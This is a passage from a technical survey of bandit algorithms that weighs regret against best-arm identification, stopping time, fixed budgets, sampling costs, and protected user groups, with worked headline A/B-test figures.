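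The UCB_α algorithm plays the arm for which the average plus α·w is highest, where α is greater than 1. It stops when one arm's average minus w exceeds the other's average plus w.

With α = 1, the learner keeps the two upper bounds nearly equal, so the intervals it uses for stopping keep overlapping. A larger α makes it pull the worse arm more often. When the test ends, the better arm has been pulled about ((α + 1)/(α − 1))² times as often as the other. This ratio is 25 for α = 1.5, 9 for α = 2, and close to 1 when α is very large.

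The next table applies these rules to the two headlines, with σ² = 1/4 and δ = 0.000001, assuming the observed rates equal the true ones. The first row uses equal sampling with Degenne and colleagues' stopping rule for it.

| Sampling rule | Visitors | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 3,600 | 178 |
| UCB_α, α = 1.5 | 36,700 | 136 |
| UCB_α, α = 2 | 17,200 | 168 |
| UCB_α, α = 4 | 9,300 | 243 |
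| UCB_α, α = 32 | 7,700 | 360 |

These tests are shorter than they would be with a strict one-in-a-million guarantee. The proofs allow an error probability of up to 23δ·ln(1/δ), which is about 1 in 3,100 here.

When α is 4 or more, UCB_α does worse than equal sampling in both columns. It builds a separate interval for each arm, while the equal-sampling rule tests the difference between the averages directly, which takes half as much data. Degenne and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulated tests with normally distributed rewards and a gap of 1. Compared with equal sampling, α values of 1.5 and 2 gave lower regret but longer tests, while values of 4 or more gave higher regret and longer tests.

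The theorem bounds regret by

(8σ²·c_α/Δ + Δ)·ln(1/δ)

and the length of the test by

((α² + 1)/(α − 1)²)·(16σ²·c_α/Δ² + 1)·ln(1/δ),

apart from terms that matter less as δ shrinks. The constant c_α is the smaller of (α + 1)²/4 and 4α²/(α − 1)². For α = 2 and the two headlines, the bounds are about 620 clicks and 62,000 visitors, nearly four times the figures in the table.

Degenne and colleagues also cover returning users, whose purchases aren't independent. The learner assigns each user to one version for the whole test and averages the results per user before comparing versions. Variation between users then affects the length of the test much more than noise in a single visit does. They warn that a bandit algorithm may do badly if users' arrival times are related to their behavior.

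### The lowest regret for a given confidence

Yang, Tan and Jin (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*, look at one end of the trade-off. Their learner has to name the best arm with error probability at most δ, and its only aim is to have as little regret as possible by the time it stops. They prove that the regret must be at least about

ln(1/δ) × (sum of Δ/kl(μ, μ*) over the inferior arms),

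where μ is an arm's mean and μ* the best arm's. The sum is the same one that multiplies ln T in the Lai–Robbins bound. For the two headlines at δ = 0.000001, the bound is 68 clicks.

To reach this minimum, the learner has to pull the best arm until its mean is almost certain, which makes the test long. Yang and colleagues prove that the number of rounds must grow faster than ln(1/δ) for any learner that reaches the minimum regret as δ goes to zero. In the table of shares, this corresponds to letting q shrink towards zero.

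Double KL-UCB keeps two upper confidence bounds for each arm. One is a low-regret bound that grows with ln t. The other also contains ln(1/δ) and is used to pick a challenger from the remaining arms. The algorithm plays the challenger with probability 1/ln ln(1/δ), capped at one half. As δ goes to zero, its regret matches the lower bound, and the length of its run grows more slowly than ln(1/δ)·(ln ln(1/δ))².

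The double logarithm changes so slowly that at δ = 0.000001 the algorithm still plays the challenger 38% of the time, and this share falls to 10% only when δ is about 10^−9,566. In the experiments, the algorithm didn't always have lower regret than Track-and-Stop at moderate δ. Dividing the challenger's probability by five fixed this.

How much can a designer lose by minimising the number of samples instead? For two arms that are nearly tied, the regret is about twice the minimum, as with the 138 and 69 clicks in the earlier examples. Yang and colleagues show that the ratio can be arbitrarily large. If the arms pay with probability 1 − μ and μ, the fastest test samples them equally, and the ratio of the two regrets is

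kl(μ, 1 − μ)/(2·kl(μ, 1/2)),

which grows like ln(1/μ)/(2 ln 2) as μ approaches zero. It is 3.5 for μ = 0.01 and 6.7 for μ = 0.0001.

This is because a failure is stronger evidence when the best arm is known to succeed almost every time. With μ = 0.01, each pull of the worse arm then provides 4.5 units of evidence. Under equal sampling, the learner also has to rule out the possibility that both arms succeed half the time, and one pull of each arm provides a total of only 1.3 units of evidence against it.

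However, the ratio is large only when the problem is easy. At μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001, the two regrets are about 11 and 3 rewards. This difference would matter if each failure harmed a patient, but probably not if each failure lost a click.

### Committing early in a long run

*Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (Zhang and Ying, 2023) considers a run of known length T in which the learner must permanently commit to one arm. Zhang and Ying want total regret to match the Lai–Robbins rate, the probability of a wrong commitment to be of order 1/T, and the learner to commit as early as possible. Explore-then-commit with equal sampling commits early but has twice the lowest possible regret when the gap is unknown.

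Their algorithm, EOCP, explores optimistically and commits pessimistically. With normally distributed noise of variance 1, it works as follows:

1. Set l slightly above ln T, by an amount of order √(ln T).
2. Play the arm with the highest average plus √(2l/n), where n is the arm's number of pulls.
3. After about 8Kl/Δ₀² rounds, commit to the arm with the highest average minus √(2l/n). Here Δ₀ is a known lower bound on the smallest gap.

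The cautious rule in step 3 suits the data from step 2 because optimistic exploration pulls the best arm most. That arm therefore has the narrowest interval, so the rule subtracts the least from its estimated mean.

If no lower bound on the gap is available, a variant called EOCP-UG stops exploring once one arm has been pulled about l times as often as any other. Both versions have regret of at most 2·ln T/Δ for each inferior arm, plus a term of order √(ln T). The number of rounds before committing is of order ln T for EOCP and ln²T for EOCP-UG.

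Part of this difference is unavoidable. Zhang and Ying prove that if a learner uses the data to decide when to stop, and its regret is within order √(ln T) of the optimal rate, it needs at least order (ln T)^1.5/Δ² rounds. The calculation with shares gives the same rate. Giving the worse arm a share q raises regret above the minimum by roughly a fraction q, so q can be at most of order 1/√(ln T), and the test takes order ln T/(qΔ²) rounds. A learner that knows a lower bound on the gap can stop sooner because it doesn't have to rule out near-ties. It isn't known whether any algorithm achieves the power of 1.5.

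In simulations with a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, averaged over 100,000 runs, EOCP and EOCP-UG both stopped exploring after about 1,000 rounds. The proven upper bound for EOCP-UG is about 6,100 rounds, so it may be loose. EOCP had more regret than UCB at first but about 20% less by the end, because UCB kept returning to the worse arm. All three algorithms have the same leading term in their regret, so this difference comes from smaller terms that are left out of the asymptotic analysis.

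### When the number of rounds is fixed

A trial may have money for exactly T patients, which leaves no stopping time to choose. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2023), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, adapt lil'UCB to this case. Their algorithm, BoBW-lil'UCB(γ), plays the arm with the highest average plus a bonus of order

σ·√(ln(ln(n)/γ)/n),

and recommends the arm with the highest average after T rounds. A smaller γ widens the bonus, so the learner explores more.

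With γ = (ln T)/T, regret is at most of order ln T times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms, and also at most of order √(KT)·ln T. With the smallest γ for which the theorem holds, the chance of error falls exponentially with T. For the two headlines, the bound on this chance is about 2·exp(−T/7,200), ignoring smaller factors. The bound reaches one in a million only after more than 100,000 visitors, compared with 2,760 for equal sampling with a known gap. The smallest γ also depends on the gaps, so a designer can't compute it in advance.

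Zhong and colleagues also prove that every algorithm faces this trade-off. Take all problems with K arms, rewards between 0 and 1, and gaps of at least Δ. If an algorithm's chance of error is at most exp(−φ)/4 on all of them, its regret on at least one is at least

φ·(K − 1)/(8Δ).

With 64 arms and a gap of 0.05, this is about 510 for an error of 1% and 1,960 for an error of one in a million. For the error to fall exponentially with T, both φ and the regret have to be proportional to T. This gives explicit constants for the conflict that the theorem by Bubeck and colleagues establishes.

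The upper and lower bounds for BoBW-lil'UCB have nearly the same form when all the inferior arms have equal gaps. When the gaps differ widely, the bounds are further apart, so the exact frontier is still unknown.

Zhong and colleagues compared their algorithm with UCB_α on simulated arms, on 22 films from the MovieLens ratings, and on 109 compounds tested against a protein relevant to cancer. Across 10,000 runs of each, their algorithm had an error rate below 1%, took fewer rounds and had less regret. But the comparison favours a fixed budget. Their algorithm stops at a preset time and they measure its error afterwards, while UCB_α has to collect enough evidence to guarantee its error rate before it stops. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that no completely fair comparison is possible.

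### When the answer isn't worth its price

If two headlines are nearly tied, guessing may be the best plan. *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (Harding and Kandasamy, 2025) charges the learner a fixed amount c for every pull and a penalty for a wrong answer, either the probability of error or the simple regret. Its example is a firm that pays to show several advertisements to a focus group. Regret during the test doesn't count, so the total is the earlier sum without its first term, divided by the number of people who will see the result.

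With two arms, telling them apart costs about cσ²/Δ², leaving out logarithms, while a guess loses at most Δ. Guessing is therefore better when Δ is below about

(cσ²)^(1/3).

Harding and Kandasamy prove a lower bound that changes form at this threshold. For larger gaps, the loss under the best plan falls roughly like 1/Δ² as the gap grows. For smaller gaps, the bound is Δ/4. If a test loses one click per visitor and a million people will see the result, c is one millionth and the threshold is a gap of about 0.006. With only 10,000 people, it is about 0.03.

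The learner doesn't know the gap, so it can't tell in advance whether to guess. DBCARE uses successive elimination but limits the number of pulls per arm, and the limit rises for the remaining arms as others are eliminated. If it reaches the limit with more than one arm left, it chooses the one with the highest average. For two headlines and a c of one millionth, the limit is about 3,500 showings of each.

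For simple regret, DBCARE's worst-case cost is within a factor of order log K of the best possible, apart from the cost of a few pulls. When the gap is tiny, its cost is still higher than that of guessing, and this is conjectured to be unavoidable for any algorithm with a good worst-case cost.

Simulations with two arms and c = 0.0001 compared DBCARE with fixed budgets of 10 and 500 pulls and with fixed error rates of 10% and 1%. The 10-pull budget did badly at moderate gaps, the 500-pull budget wasted pulls at large gaps, and both fixed error rates led to very long tests at small gaps. DBCARE did reasonably well at every gap tested. It suits a company that knows what a test costs but has no good reason to choose a particular error rate δ.

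### When the size of the difference matters

A company may need to know how much better one version is, for example because it costs more to run. A low-regret learner rarely tries the inferior arms, so its estimates of their mean rewards, and of the gaps between them and the best arm, remain imprecise. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023) study this trade-off in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*.

Suppose a site has shown the worse of two headlines 680 times in a million visits. The standard error of the estimated gap between their click rates is about 0.019, no better than if the site had split just 2,760 visitors equally between them. Splitting the whole million equally would reduce the error to 0.001 but lose 50,000 clicks. In general, showing the worse headline m times gives an error of order 1/√m and a regret of mΔ, where Δ is the true gap, so halving the error quadruples the regret.

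A design is Pareto-optimal if no other design does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. In *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, Xie, Cao and Xu (2026) extend the analysis to learners that choose several arms at once. They find that observing each arm's reward separately, instead of only the combined result, improves the best achievable trade-off, mainly because the estimates become more accurate.

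*Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) covers experiments in which one person's treatment affects other people's outcomes. In such experiments, regret must grow in proportion to T for the estimation error to fall at the usual rate of T^(−1/2).

### Letting one group explore for another

The designs so far treat all users alike. In *Tiered Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues instead divide users into a group that accepts the risks of exploration and a group that should be protected from them. The first group might be paid volunteers in a medical trial or users of a free service, and the second might be cautious patients or paying customers.

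The learner runs an ordinary low-regret algorithm on the exploring group. For the protected group, it uses the same data but plays the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. In the earlier UCB1 example, after 850 showings of the better headline and 150 of the worse, the next exploring visitor sees the worse one. A protected visitor sees the better one, because its lower bound is 0.47 and the other's is 0.20.

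Huang and colleagues prove, for both bandits and MDPs, that the protected group's expected regret stays below a constant however long the run lasts, if the minimum gap is positive. The exploring group's regret still grows logarithmically, at close to the usual rate, so this group doesn't have to explore more to protect the other.

In the worst case, the division doesn't help. For MDPs, the protected group's minimax regret over T episodes is still of order √(H³SAT), even if the exploring group ignores its own losses and collects the best possible data. On the hardest problems, policies differ so little that nobody can tell them apart until late in the run, and until then the protected group faces the same uncertainty.

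The method also requires both groups to respond to the policies in the same way. Paying customers may click on different headlines from users of the free service, and volunteers for a trial may be healthier than other patients. The best policy for the exploring group could then be wrong for the protected group, and the exploring group's data wouldn't show this. Huang and colleagues leave this case to future work.
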